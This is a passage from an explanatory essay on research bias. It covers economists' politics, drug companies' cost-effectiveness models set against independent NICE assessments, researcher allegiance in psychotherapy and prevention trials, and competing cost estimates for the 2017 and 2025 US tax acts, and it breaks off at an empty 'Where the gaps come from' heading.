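A better version of the immigration experiment would need many more researchers on the less common side. If estimates varied as much as they did in 2022, detecting a gap half the size of the disputed one would take roughly 65 teams on each side. Economics may be the best field for recruiting them. Jelveh and colleagues cite a study of voter registration in California that found 2.8 Democrats for every Republican among economists and 44 among sociologists.

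The question should be one where each side prefers a different answer, such as the effect of top tax rates on work. The organizers would need to set the discipline categories, the weights and the outcome measure before seeing any results, which would have prevented most of Borjas and Breznau's argument with their critics. They could also record every model each team ran, including those it discarded. Borjas and Breznau say their data cannot show how teams arrived at their final models. A full record would show whether teams kept trying models for longer after getting an unwelcome answer.

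Nobody can randomly assign people's politics, but a study's organizers could randomly choose which teams see the direction of their results. For half the teams, the organizers would secretly either reverse the sign of the main variable or leave it alone, and reveal the true direction only after the teams had committed to a model. If conservative and liberal teams disagreed only when they could see the direction, political influence would be the likely explanation. If they disagreed just as much without seeing it, differences in training and methods would be the more likely cause.

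Following the same economists over time would be less useful for studying the effect of politics than the effect of employers, because economists' politics hardly change. Jelveh and colleagues suggest that more credible research designs and plans registered in advance would probably reduce the influence of politics on individual estimates. They also warn that requiring them could push researchers toward fields where their colleagues share their views.

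## Do drug companies' cost-effectiveness models favor their products?

A drug company can gain or lose a great deal from a single number in a model, whereas an economist with strong views on taxes rarely earns more because an estimate came out high. Many health services and insurers compare a drug's health benefits with its cost before they agree to pay for it. In many countries, the company has to submit that calculation itself.

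### Paying for a year of good health

Health economists measure a treatment's benefit in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. They give each year of life a weight, usually between 0 for a state as bad as death and 1 for full health, and add up the weights. Ten years at a weight of 0.5 make 5 QALYs, and so do five years in full health. The weights usually come from surveys that ask people how they would value living with particular health problems.

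The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio then compares a new treatment with an existing one, the comparator:

ratio = (cost of new − cost of old) ÷ (QALYs with new − QALYs with old)

Suppose the old treatment costs 20,000 per patient and gives 5.0 QALYs, and a new drug costs 50,000 and gives 5.5. The new drug costs 30,000 more and adds 0.5 QALYs, so its ratio is 60,000 per QALY gained. A health service that pays up to 50,000 per QALY would turn it down or ask for a lower price.

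The extra 0.5 QALYs could come from a drug that improves a patient's quality of life by 0.1 for five years. If the trial lasted only two years, the modeler has to assume how long the improvement continues. Assuming seven years instead of five raises the gain to 0.7 QALYs and lowers the ratio to about 43,000, which is under the threshold. The trial can't show which assumption is right, because the two differ only after year five.

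The threshold also limits what the company can charge. At 50,000 per QALY, a gain of 0.5 QALYs justifies an extra cost of 25,000 per patient and a gain of 0.7 justifies 35,000, so the two additional years are worth up to 10,000 per patient to the company. If it charges the full amount and the drug adds only 0.5, the health service pays 70,000 per QALY.

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides which treatments the health service should fund, uses a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, according to *Systematic review of cost-effectiveness analyses of weight loss interventions for knee osteoarthritis*. Researchers who compare published studies often use thresholds of $50,000, $100,000 and $150,000.

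### Company-funded and other published analyses

In 1999, Friedberg and colleagues reported that company-sponsored analyses of new cancer drugs were less likely than others to reach unfavorable results. Two years later, the same group compared company and nonprofit analyses of six cancer drugs and then softened its conclusions about costs.

*Bias in published cost effectiveness studies* (Bell, Urbach and colleagues, 2006) extended the question to all of medicine. It covered 494 studies published up to 2001, which reported 1,433 cost-effectiveness ratios. The median ratio was about $13,000 per QALY in company-funded studies and $27,000 in studies with other funders. A third of the studies did not name a funder, and their median was in between, at about $19,000, as one would expect if some of them had undisclosed company funding.

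A later comparison covered analyses of single drugs from 2004 to 2009. John-Baptiste and Bell (2010) report in *Industry sponsored bias in cost effectiveness analyses* that about 95 percent of the 138 company-sponsored analyses reached favorable results, compared with 50 percent of the rest. They add that some of the methods behind those figures were unclear.

The largest study is Xie and Zhou's *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis* (2022). They used a Tufts University registry of analyses published in English since 1976. After they excluded 1,810 entries without a usable ratio, 8,192 analyses remained, of which companies had funded 2,437 (29.7 percent) in whole or in part. They used the first ratio recorded for each analysis, usually the main estimate, and adjusted for disease, region, period, type of treatment, study design, quality score and other factors.

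The table compares their results with those of Bell and colleagues. Each odds ratio is for a result under the given threshold, with the 95 percent confidence interval in brackets.

| | Bell and colleagues | Xie and Zhou |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses | 494 | 8,192 |
| Company-funded | 18% | 29.7% |
| Odds ratio, under $20,000 | 2.1 (1.3–3.3) | – |
| Odds ratio, under $50,000 | 3.2 (1.8–5.7) | 2.06 (1.82–2.33) |
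| Odds ratio, under $100,000 | 3.3 (1.6–6.8) | 2.95 (2.52–3.44) |
| Odds ratio, under $150,000 | – | 3.34 (2.80–3.99) |

The thresholds differ slightly because Xie and Zhou converted all ratios to 2021 dollars, while Bell and colleagues left theirs in publication-year dollars.

The gap between company-funded analyses and the others hardly changes with the threshold when measured in percentage points. About 78 percent of company-funded analyses and 65 percent of the others came in under $50,000, a difference of 13 points. Under $150,000, the figures were about 93 and 81 percent, a difference of 12 points. The odds ratios in the right-hand column rise with the threshold because so few analyses are left above it.

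Xie and Zhou also compared the ratios in the 5,877 analyses that found the new treatment both more effective and more expensive. The ratios in company-funded analyses were 33 percent lower, with a margin of error from 26 to 40 percent. In the example above, a 33 percent cut would take the drug from 60,000 to about 40,000 per QALY. Assuming two more years of benefit lowered the drug's ratio by 29 percent, so a single favorable assumption can produce a gap almost as large as the average one.

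The size of the gap varied. Among analyses of drugs, cost-effectiveness ratios were 42 percent lower when a company funded the work, while for other treatments the difference was 11 percent and not statistically significant. Analyses that relied on a model showed a gap of 35 percent. Those that calculated costs and benefits directly from trial patients showed no gap, but there were only 596 such analyses, and the margin of error is wide enough to include a gap of 20 percent. Xie and Zhou attribute this difference between model-based and trial-based analyses partly to the rules on registering trials in advance and partly to modelers' freedom to pick inputs from many sources. They cite two earlier studies in which company-sponsored analyses tended to use inputs that favored the product.

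Their comparison group probably makes the gap look smaller than it is, because it includes analyses that named no sponsor. They also could not judge whether each analysis used a suitable comparator, since the registry does not record that. *Perspective and Costing in Cost-Effectiveness Analysis, 1974–2018* reports a similar pattern without such adjustments. When analysts counted only the health sector's costs, the median was $18,000 per QALY for company-sponsored ratios and $31,000 for others. When they counted costs to society, the medians were $27,000 and $36,000.

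*Facilitating bias in cost-effectiveness analysis* calls Xie and Zhou's finding "unexceptional" and makes the broader criticism that assumptions drive modeled claims about value. Analyses without company money indeed don't prove what a drug is worth. Two-thirds of them also came in under $50,000, and their authors may have had their own reasons to prefer a good result.

### Do companies simply study better drugs?

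Selection could produce this whole pattern even if companies modeled their drugs honestly, since a company has little reason to pay for an analysis of a drug that looks like poor value, or even to bring it to market. Bell and colleagues list this among three possible explanations for the many low cost-effectiveness ratios in the literature. The others are that researchers and journals lose interest in middling results, and that sponsors tune models or suppress unfavorable results. The study's data could not distinguish among the three.

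A company that knows the threshold can lower its price until the drug passes, and its low ratio would then be accurate. An outside analyst who used a higher published price would get a higher ratio for the same drug, and neither would be wrong. But pricing can also hide a favorable model. If a company assumes a gain of 0.7 QALYs and raises its price to match, its ratio ends up just under 50,000, like that of a company with a cautious model and a modest price. The generous assumption then raises what the health service pays instead of lowering the ratio.

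Comparing published studies can't settle whether drug companies' models favor their products, because company-funded and independent studies mostly examine different products. The better test compares a company's model with an independent group's model of the same drug for the same decision.

### Two models of the same drug

Under its early procedure, NICE often received two models of the same treatment. The manufacturer usually submitted one, and a university group that NICE paid to assess the evidence often built another. The company and the university group worked at the same time and often from the same clinical studies.

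Miners, Garau and colleagues (2005), in *Comparing estimates of cost effectiveness*, examined NICE's first 62 reviews and could compare the manufacturer's cost-effectiveness ratio with the independent assessors' in 27. The manufacturer's was lower in 21, the same in two and higher in four. If each side had been equally likely to have the lower ratio, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 4 would occur less than one time in a thousand. They also report a wider set of 54 comparisons in which the manufacturer's ratio was lower 25 times, equal 29 times and never higher. That conflicts with the four higher ratios in the smaller set, so the exact counts deserve some caution, but in both sets the manufacturer's ratio was lower far more often than it was higher.

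The choice of products cannot explain this result. *Exploration of the difference in results of economic submissions* (Chauhan, Miners and Fischer, 2007) examined where the difference came from. The study had data on both models for 32 of NICE's first 82 reviews, and in 29 of these both models included a measure of health benefit. It split each cost-effectiveness ratio into four parts, the cost and the benefit of the new treatment and of the comparator.

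| Quantity | Reviews in which the manufacturer's figure was higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of the new treatment | 8 of 32 | 0.004 |
| Extra benefit of the new treatment | 21 of 29 | 0.012 |
| Total cost of the new treatment | 9 of 32 | 0.010 |
| Total cost of the comparator | 14 of 32 | 0.298 |
| Total benefit of the new treatment | 13 of 29 | 0.355 |
| Total benefit of the comparator | 7 of 29 | 0.004 |

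Manufacturers assumed lower treatment costs for patients on their own drug, and worse health for patients on the older treatment, than the university groups did. Their health estimates for patients on their own drug were no higher than the university groups' estimates.

Such differences can matter even when the two models' totals are close, because the ratio depends on the gaps between totals. In the earlier example, the new drug cost 50,000 and gave 5.5 QALYs, and the old one cost 20,000 and gave 5.0. Suppose the manufacturer puts the new drug's cost at 48,000 and the old drug's benefit at 4.9 QALYs. These changes of 4 and 2 percent reduce the extra cost to 28,000 and raise the extra benefit to 0.6, so the ratio falls from 60,000 to about 47,000 and the drug passes.

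The period the models covered did not differ systematically. It was longer in the manufacturer's model in 12 reviews, longer in the university group's in nine and equal in nine. The two sides may still have assumed different durations of benefit, because two models can both cover a patient's lifetime but assume that a drug stops working at different times.

Chauhan and colleagues wanted to trace the gap to particular inputs, such as the price of a drug or the risk that a disease would get worse. They could not match the inputs, because the two models of the same drug were often built so differently and described so poorly. They also note that a model with sicker patients may show higher costs and benefits throughout without any change in the ratio, which could distort a comparison of the four parts, but their tests found only weak evidence of this. The researchers had ties to both sides,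 as one worked at an institute with some drug industry funding and the other two had worked for NICE.

### Which side is off?

Insider knowledge, such as how many doses patients really use, could explain why a manufacturer expects lower treatment costs. It explains less convincingly why the manufacturer rates the older treatment poorly, since another company may make that treatment and doctors may have used it for years. Still, a company that tested its drug against the older treatment would have detailed data on both groups of patients.

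The independent groups could also be biased against the drugs, since they work for a body that has to control spending. *Comparing Manufacturer Submitted and Pan-Canadian Oncology Drug Review Reanalysed Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratios* considers this possibility in Canada, where panels of academic researchers reworked the ratios that companies submitted for new cancer drugs. The panels gave a low and a high estimate for each drug, and the companies' ratios were consistently below both. The paper argues that the panels are unlikely to be biased, because their members were independent of both the companies and the payers, and different researchers reviewed different drugs.

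This is a fair argument against personal or financial bias, but a reviewer's task can also bias the result. Someone looking for flaws in a company's model tends to concentrate on assumptions that seem too generous. If the model also contains a few that are too harsh, the reviewer may leave them alone, and the reworked ratio will come out too high. This objection applies less to the early NICE comparisons, because the university groups often built separate models.

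NICE changed that procedure in the mid-2000s. For many drugs, only the manufacturer now submits a model, and an academic group critiques it. Chauhan and colleagues saw one advantage in NICE's committees no longer having to compare two models that were hardly comparable. *Inside the ‘Black Box’ of Pharmaceuticalisation* links the change to criticism from some companies, patient organizations and politicians, and argues that it gave industry's data more prominence. The change also made the most informative test of company models harder to repeat. Other countries may have no independent check at all. Xie and Zhou note that many low- and middle-income countries rely on published analyses because they lack the capacity to do their own, and that bias in those analyses could lead them to pay more.

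### The trials behind the models

Both sides usually take their estimates of a drug's benefit from clinical trials, which companies often pay for too. *Appraisals by Health Technology Assessment Agencies of Economic Evaluations* examined 108 company submissions for cancer drugs in Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia. Two-thirds relied mainly on a single phase 3 trial, the large test that usually precedes a drug's approval.

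The standard evidence on sponsored trials is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin, Bero and others for Cochrane, which specializes in summarizing medical research. It combined 75 papers that, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, had compared more than 8,000 trials. Company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. For example, if half of the independent studies reported that a product worked, about 64 percent of the company-sponsored ones would. There was too little evidence on side effects to show a difference.

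Lundh and colleagues also checked whether company studies were of lower quality. They found no difference between company studies and others in how well they randomized patients, kept track of them or reported the planned outcomes. Company studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. They concluded that standard checks of study quality could not explain the gap. Conclusions also agreed with results less often in company-sponsored studies, which suggests that part of the gap arises when authors interpret their findings. The pooled figures do not rule out that selection also contributes.

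Quality scores don't explain the gap in cost-effectiveness analyses either. Company-funded studies scored lower than the others in the review by Bell and colleagues, but more often received the highest scores in Xie and Zhou's larger sample. Both reviews found lower, and so more favorable, cost-effectiveness ratios in the company-funded studies. In Xie and Zhou's sample, the gap was 38 percent among the highest-scoring analyses and not significant among the lowest-scoring ones.

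Comparing two models of the same drug also won't reveal bias in a trial that both models use. Suppose the drug in the example adds 0.4 QALYs, but the trial measured a gain of 0.5. The true cost would be 75,000 per QALY. The independent group would calculate 60,000, and the manufacturer, with its more favorable assumptions, about 47,000.

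## Do researchers find better results for treatments they believe in?

Unlike drug companies, most people who test psychotherapies have little money at stake. Nobody can patent a way of talking to patients, although a therapy's inventor may earn something from books and training courses. Many researchers still have strong views about which therapy works, often because they trained in it or helped develop it. Their trials offer a way to study how researchers' beliefs affect results without a sponsor's influence.

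### Measuring a belief

Reviewers can't observe a researcher's allegiance directly, so they usually rate it from published papers, an approach called the reprint method. Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy*, used a scale from 0 to 5. A trial scored 5 if one of its authors had developed the therapy and also trained or supervised the therapists, and 4 if an author had only developed it. Weaker ties, such as training the therapists, scored 1 to 3. Two raters read each paper's introduction, methods and references but not its results, because a rater who knows which therapy won may see enthusiasm for it in the rest of the paper. The raters agreed on 216 of the 240 trials.

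In *The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances*, Luborsky, Diguer and colleagues (1999) used reprint ratings, but also asked colleagues who knew each researcher well to rate the researcher's preferences, and asked the researchers to rate their own. In 29 comparisons of one treatment with another, each of the three measures was significantly correlated with which treatment did better. Together they explained 69 percent of the variance in outcomes.

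A link between researchers' preferences and trial results that explains 69 percent of the variance is very strong. With a link that strong, if half of all researchers preferred therapy A, half preferred therapy B, and every trial had a winner, the researcher's preferred therapy would win about 92 trials in 100.

There are good reasons to doubt that the link is usually so strong. The sample was small, and colleagues' ratings agreed only moderately with the researchers' own. Luborsky and colleagues reviewed finished studies, so a researcher whose therapy had done better may have wrongly remembered preferring it all along. Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues (2016) nevertheless cite the 69 percent as a finding about psychotherapy research in general.

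Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013), in *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*, combined 30 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.26 between researchers' allegiance to a therapy and its results. This is about 7 percent of the variance, and in the example above the preferred therapy would do better in about 63 trials in 100. The correlation held across different treatments, groups of patients and ways of measuring allegiance.

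Clinical Philosophy's *allegiance effects* (2016) points out that reviewers who believed in the allegiance effect were more likely to find it. They may have been better at spotting allegiance, or their belief may have biased their reviews.

### Trials against no treatment or usual care

Dragioti and colleagues used 30 Cochrane reviews to examine trials that compared a therapy with a control such as a waiting list or usual care. They calculated the therapy's odds ratio separately for trials with and without allegiance, then divided the first by the second. A result above 1 means the therapy looked better when an author had a tie to it.

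| Group of trials | Ratio of odds ratios | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 1.31 | 1.03–1.66 |
| Author developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists | 2.39 | 1.15–4.99 |
| Author developed the therapy | 1.36 | 1.07–1.72 |
| Author had a weaker tie | 0.64 | 0.31–1.30 |
| Researchers checked how therapists delivered the therapy | 0.99 | 0.62–1.56 |
| Researchers did not check | 1.54 | 1.01–2.35 |
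| Cognitive behavioral therapy only | 1.07 | 0.85–1.34 |

Suppose that 30 of every 100 untreated patients recover, and that trials without allegiance find that 46 of every 100 treated patients recover. The 1.31 figure then means that trials with allegiance would find about 53.

Dragioti and colleagues emphasize that the effect was significant only in trials where nobody had checked how the therapy was delivered, and that it was absent for cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches patients to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. But the confidence intervals for checked trials and for cognitive behavioral therapy both include 1.31, the average for all trials, so the data do not show that the effect was different in these groups. The effect also varied a lot between reviews, and in 12 of the 30 the therapy looked better in the trials without allegiance.

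### Does success cause belief?

Researchers may develop an allegiance to a treatment because it succeeded, just as economists' politics may follow from their findings. Leykin and DeRubeis raised this objection in *Allegiance in Psychotherapy Outcome Research* (2009), arguing that an association between allegiance and results does not prove bias.

Suppose therapy A helps 60 patients in 100 and therapy B helps 50. Eight of ten researchers know this and prefer A, while two prefer B. All ten run honest trials and find A ahead by 10 percentage points. The researcher's preferred therapy is 10 points ahead in eight trials and 10 points behind in two, for an average lead of 6 points. A meta-analysis would report an allegiance effect even though no researcher had biased their trial.

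Comparing how supporters of therapy A and supporters of therapy B rate the same two therapies would show whether their beliefs bias their results. If A is truly 10 points better and neither camp is biased, both will find that 10-point lead. If both camps are biased, A's supporters might find it ahead by 15 points and B's supporters by only 5.

Researchers have tested in several ways whether allegiance is linked to results simply because researchers prefer the better therapy. *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis* (Munder et al., 2011) examined 79 comparisons of therapies for depression or post-traumatic stress disorder and found a stronger link in lower-quality studies. If researchers simply preferred the better therapy, the link should be at least as strong in good studies, which measure real differences more accurately.

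They also found that the treatments' conceptual quality, meaning how well thought-out each one was, accounted for part of the link. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* explains how a researcher's enthusiasm for one treatment could weaken the comparison treatment, if therapists are less committed to it or deliver it less well. Having the same therapists deliver both treatments does not fully solve the problem, because they may prefer one of the two, as Falkenström, Markowitz and colleagues (2012) point out in *Can Psychotherapists Function as Their Own Controls?*

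Researchers have also tried to control for real differences between treatments, for example by comparing only therapies that work about equally well. If allegiance only reflected which therapy was better, it would not predict outcomes in these comparisons. Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012), in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, found that it still explained 12 percent of the variance in outcomes.

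Together, these tests make it unlikely that the treatments' success alone explains the link between researchers' preferences and their results. Success could still explain part of it, because those preferences respond to evidence and no method controls perfectly for real differences between treatments.

### Developers and outside evaluators

Social programs also tend to get better results in studies run by people closely involved in them, such as their designers. Criminologists searched 50 earlier meta-analyses and found 12 that had tested for this pattern, 11 of which reported it. The criminologists then analyzed 300 randomized trials of programs to reduce reoffending and found the same pattern.

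Eisner (2009), in *No Effects in Independent Prevention Trials*, contrasts two explanations for why prevention programs show larger effects in their developers' trials than in independent ones. The "cynical" view is that developers' financial or personal stake biases their analysis. The "high fidelity" view is that programs work better when their developers make sure staff deliver them properly. Eisner, who had run an independent trial of one of these programs, concluded that the evidence could not rule out a substantial bias.

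The high fidelity explanation would make both sets of results correct. Suppose a program cuts reoffending by 20 percent when well-trained staff deliver every session, and by 8 percent when a busy agency delivers half of them. The developer's trial will find 20 percent and an outside trial may find 8. A city considering buying the program should still expect about 8 percent unless it can match the developer's supervision.

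David Olds, who developed a program of nurse visits to low-income mothers, defends developers' trials in *In Support of Disciplined Passion* (2009). He argues that Eisner pays too little attention to how hard it is to reproduce a program elsewhere, and cites a review in which well-delivered programs had effects two to three times as large as poorly delivered ones. Two of Eisner's own examples point in different directions:

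- Project ALERT aimed to prevent drug use among schoolchildren. Its developers found benefits and an independent trial found none. The independent evaluators later found some effects in groups whose leaders were more conscientious, sociable and confident, which fits the high fidelity view. But they found this only after the main result had come out negative.
- Reconnecting Youth brought together teenagers at high risk of drug use. Independent evaluators found that it increased harmful behavior, and that the harm grew as staff followed the program more closely. That is the opposite of what the high fidelity view predicts. Olds blames the original favorable result on a flawed comparison, because many more teenagers had refused to join the program group than the control group.

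In *Can Disciplined Passion Overcome the Cynical View?*, Welsh, Braga and Hollis-Peel (2012) examined 42 studies of police strategies and found that studies with more involved evaluators did not report larger effects. They see this as evidence against the cynical view, but it also counts against the high fidelity view, which predicts larger effects when evaluators help to run a program.

### Independent evaluators can be biased too

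Sherman and Strang (2009), who have spent years testing restorative justice conferences between offenders and their victims, argue in *Testing for Analysts’ Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments* that outside evaluators may be biased against success, since they may want to expose a popular program as a failure. They cite a 1974 report in which independent evaluators concluded that extra police patrols in Kansas City had no effect on crime. Robberies had fallen substantially where patrols increased, but the experiment covered only 15 police beats, too few for the difference to be statistically significant. Nearly two decades later, a trial that Sherman helped run at 110 crime hot spots reached the opposite conclusion.

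Sherman and Strang reported worse results for their own program than independent evaluators did. They analyzed four trials in Canberra and found an average effect of zero on reconvictions. Independent evaluators analyzed eight other trials, seven in Britain and one in Indianapolis, and found that the program reduced reconvictions by 0.19 standard deviations. Sherman and Strang acknowledge that the places, the offenders and the quality of delivery also differed.

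Their account also shows how hard it is to say who is independent. In Canberra they considered themselves independent evaluators, but they also trained the police and worked to improve the program. In Britain they were the developers, and the government invited them to comment on the evaluators' draft report. Sherman suggested pooling the seven trials and counting how often people reoffended, not only whether they did. The lead evaluator added that analysis, which showed a statistically significant 27 percent fewer reconvictions. The change may have been an improvement, but a reviewer who classed the British result as independent would miss the developers' part in it.

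### Tests in schools

In *Average effect sizes in developer-commissioned and independent evaluations* (2020), Wolf, Morrison and colleagues compared evaluations of school programs in the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government database. Evaluations that developers had carried out or paid for found substantially larger effects than independent ones. Wolf and colleagues also report evidence that the gap did not arise simply because the developers' programs were better. Money is part of the explanation, since many developers sell their programs to schools.

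According to Kappan, an education magazine, Wolf suggested that developers may leave unfavorable results unpublished, exclude students unlikely to benefit, or write their own tests. A later analysis of 373 studies, which EdCentral summarizes, found larger effects on tests written by a program's developers or by the researchers studying it than on independent tests.

A test written by a program's developer can be fair. If the program teaches 20 words, a test of those words will show a large gain and a general reading test will show almost none. Both results are accurate, but a school that wants better readers should care more about the general test.

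### Trials run by rival camps

When supporters of rival treatments run a trial together, they can test directly whether allegiance affects the results. Wilson, Wilfley and colleagues (2011) did this for binge eating disorder in *Allegiance Bias and Therapist Effects*. The trial compared interpersonal psychotherapy, guided self-help based on cognitive behavioral therapy, and a weight loss program, and its investigators favored different treatments. If allegiance had affected the results, each treatment should have done better at the site where its supporters worked. Wilson and colleagues found no sign of this and concluded that well-controlled trials need not suffer from allegiance bias. This does not show that ordinary trials are free of it, because rivals who share a protocol can monitor each other.

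Such trials are useful partly because the rival treatments in a field rarely have equal numbers of supporters among researchers. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* (2025) reviewed trials comparing humanistic therapy, which relies on empathy and the patient's own capacity for growth, with other therapies. In a high proportion of them, the researchers' allegiance was against humanistic therapy, and many trials tested a version of it that did not count as genuine. The review recommends trials in which supporters of each approach plan and supervise their own treatment.

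### What this means for an unpaid modeler

Psychotherapy researchers' preferences predict their results even though few of them stand to gain much money, and tests suggest that reverse causation explains only part of the link. So a sincere modeler with no financial incentive is not necessarily neutral. Unlike a therapist, though, a modeler cannot make a patient feel better through her enthusiasm, which removes one of the main ways allegiance could affect results.

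The closest evidence comes from formulas that predict whether an offender will commit another crime. Lilienfeld and Jones (2008), in *Allegiance Effects in Assessment*, discuss a study by Blair, Marcus and Boccaccini suggesting that research on these formulas may also have an allegiance effect. Lilienfeld and Jones leave the cause open. Developers may apply their own scoring rules more carefully than other people do, which would be a version of the high fidelity explanation.

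A modeler can also neglect a rival model the way a researcher neglects a comparison treatment. Suppose she spends three months refining her own model of bus ridership and an afternoon setting up a competitor's. Her model misses the actual figures by 5 percent and the competitor's misses by 12. If the competitor had spent three months on his model, it might have missed by only 6. She has reported both errors correctly, but most of the gap comes from the unequal time she spent on the two models. Asking the competitor to set up his own model would fix this.

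The average effect of allegiance is too small to justify dismissing any single forecast because its author has strong views. That includes forecasts of AI progress made out of worry about its dangers. It is more useful to ask whether the author held the view before seeing the evidence, and whether anyone who disagrees has tried to reproduce the result.

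## Do institutions put different costs on the same policy?

When the US Congress considers a large tax bill, several institutions estimate its cost within weeks of each other. They all start from the same legal text, so differences between their estimates can't come from studying different policies, as they can when drug companies choose which products to model.

The Congressional Budget Office projects the federal budget, and the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation estimate the revenue effects of tax bills. Each serves both parties in Congress. The Council of Economic Advisers works for the president. Outside government, the main estimates come from the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favors lower taxes on work and investment; the Tax Policy Center, a joint project of the Urban Institute and the Brookings Institution; and two university groups, the Penn Wharton Budget Model and the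 Budget Lab at Yale.

### Conventional and dynamic scoring

A conventional estimate, or score, begins with a baseline, a projection of revenue and spending under current law. Estimators apply the new tax rules to the same economy and subtract one result from the other. They allow for some changes in behavior, such as workers taking more of their pay as tips if tips become tax-free, but they hold the size of the economy fixed. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Key Methods That CBO Used to Estimate the Macroeconomic Effects* (2026), a conventional estimate also leaves out the interest on the extra debt.

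Dynamic scoring includes the bill's effect on the economy in the cost estimate. Estimators work out how the bill changes the reward for working and the cost of investing. They then estimate how many more hours people will work and how much more equipment firms will buy, convert both into additional output, and apply tax rates to it. Some also add the cost of the higher interest rates the government has to offer lenders when it borrows more.

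Suppose a country will produce $350 trillion of output over ten years and collect 17 percent of it, or $59.5 trillion, in revenue. A tax cut has a conventional cost of $3 trillion.

| Average increase in output | Extra output (trillions) | Extra revenue (trillions) | Cost after growth (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | $3.0 |
| 0.5% | $1.75 | $0.30 | $2.7 |
| 1.5% | $5.25 | $0.89 | $2.1 |
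| 5% | $17.5 | $2.98 | About 0 |

The tax cut pays for itself only if output is about 5 percent higher on average for the whole decade. Higher interest rates can also cancel the revenue gained from higher output. If the government owes $30 trillion and the tax cut raises the interest rate on all of it by 0.1 percentage points, the government pays $30 billion more a year, or $300 billion over the decade. That equals the revenue it gains when output is 0.5 percent higher. In practice the cost builds up slowly, as old debt matures and the government borrows again at the new rate.

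The Congressional Budget Office calculates the percentage change in output by adding 0.6 times the percentage change in hours worked, 0.4 times the percentage change in capital, and any change in productivity. If a tax cut raises both hours and capital by 0.5 percent, output rises by 0.5 percent. But if government borrowing absorbs savings that firms would have invested, which economists call crowding out, capital might end up 0.75 percent lower. Output would then not change (0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.75 = 0).

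### The 2017 tax act

The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 cut the corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 percent and temporarily lowered most people's income taxes. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Conference Agreement on H.R. 1 Would Cost $1.46 Trillion* (2017) gave the conventional estimate of its cost. House rules require a dynamic estimate for major bills where practicable, but the Congressional Budget Office told Congress it could not produce one in time for the final bill. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Macroeconomic Analysis of the Conference Agreement for H.R. 1* (2017), which estimated that the act would raise output by 0.7 percent, appeared on December 22, the day the president signed the act.

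The following April, the budget office reached the same figure for the economy's potential output (Edelberg 2018, *How the 2017 Tax Act Affected CBO's Economic and Budget Projections*). The Tax Policy Center's *Macroeconomic Analysis of the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act* found little effect on output by 2027. The Tax Foundation expected a larger and lasting gain.

| Institution | Change in output | Ten-year cost |
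|---|---|---|
| Tax Policy Center | Little change by 2027 | Growth offsets about 18% over two decades |
| Joint Committee on Taxation | +0.7% on average | $1.46 trillion before growth, about $1.1 trillion after |
| Congressional Budget Office | +0.7% on average | About $1 trillion in lost revenue |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | +0.6% to +1.1% in 2027 | $1.9 to $2.2 trillion in added debt |
| Tax Foundation | +1.7% in the long run | $1.47 trillion before growth, about $0.45 trillion after |
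| Council of Economic Advisers | +3% to +5% in the long run, from business tax cuts alone | – |

The Budget Lab at Yale did not yet exist.

The Treasury claimed that growth would be 0.7 percentage points faster, which would make the economy about 7 percent larger after ten years. The Joint Committee estimated that output would be 0.7 percent larger, on average, than without the act. *JCT's Latest Analysis Confirms Tax Bills Will Produce Modest Growth*, from the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget, puts the Joint Committee's estimate for the House version of the bill at about 0.1 points of extra growth a year.

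### The 2025 tax act

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 made most of the expiring 2017 tax cuts permanent, added new ones and reduced some spending. Shortly before it passed, the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a nonprofit that campaigns against rising federal debt, collected eight estimates of the bill's cost in *CEA's Fantastical Economic Assumptions*. The committee is openly hostile to the White House's figures, but it took the numbers in the table from each institution's own work. Costs are in trillions of dollars over ten years.

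| Institution | What it estimated | Cost before growth | Cost after growth | Output in 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Economic Advisers | Senate tax provisions | 4.2 | 2.0 | +2.6% |
| Tax Foundation | Senate tax provisions | 4.7 | 3.8 | +1.1% (long run) |
| American Enterprise Institute | House bill | 2.4 | 2.1 | +0.4% (2035) |
| Tax Policy Center | House tax provisions | 3.8 | 3.6 | +0.4% |
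| Joint Committee on Taxation | House tax provisions | 3.8 | 3.7 | +0.2% (2030–2034) |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | House bill | 2.8 | 3.2 | +0.4% |
| Congressional Budget Office | House bill | 3.0 | 3.4 | +0.4% |
| Budget Lab at Yale | House bill | 2.7 | 3.5 | −0.1% |

The costs in different rows are not directly comparable, because some cover only the taxes and some include interest. It is more useful to compare the differences between the two cost columns, which show how the policy's effect on growth changes its cost. The Council of Economic Advisers estimates that this effect saves the government $2.2 trillion, while the Budget Lab estimates that it costs the government about $0.9 trillion.

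Most of these institutions updated their figures after the act became law. According to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *OBBBA Dynamic Score Comes In at $4.7 Trillion*, the budget office now expects output to be 0.7 percent higher on average through 2034. It puts the total cost, including interest, at $4.1 trillion before economic effects and $4.2 trillion after. The Tax Foundation expects output to be 0.7 percent higher in the long run, which would reduce the cost of the main tax provisions from nearly $5.2 trillion to $4.3 trillion. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *President Trump-Signed Reconciliation Bill (OBBBA)* (2025) projects that output will be 0.3 percent lower after ten years and that economic effects will raise the cost from $3.2 trillion to $3.6 trillion.

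### Where the gaps come from

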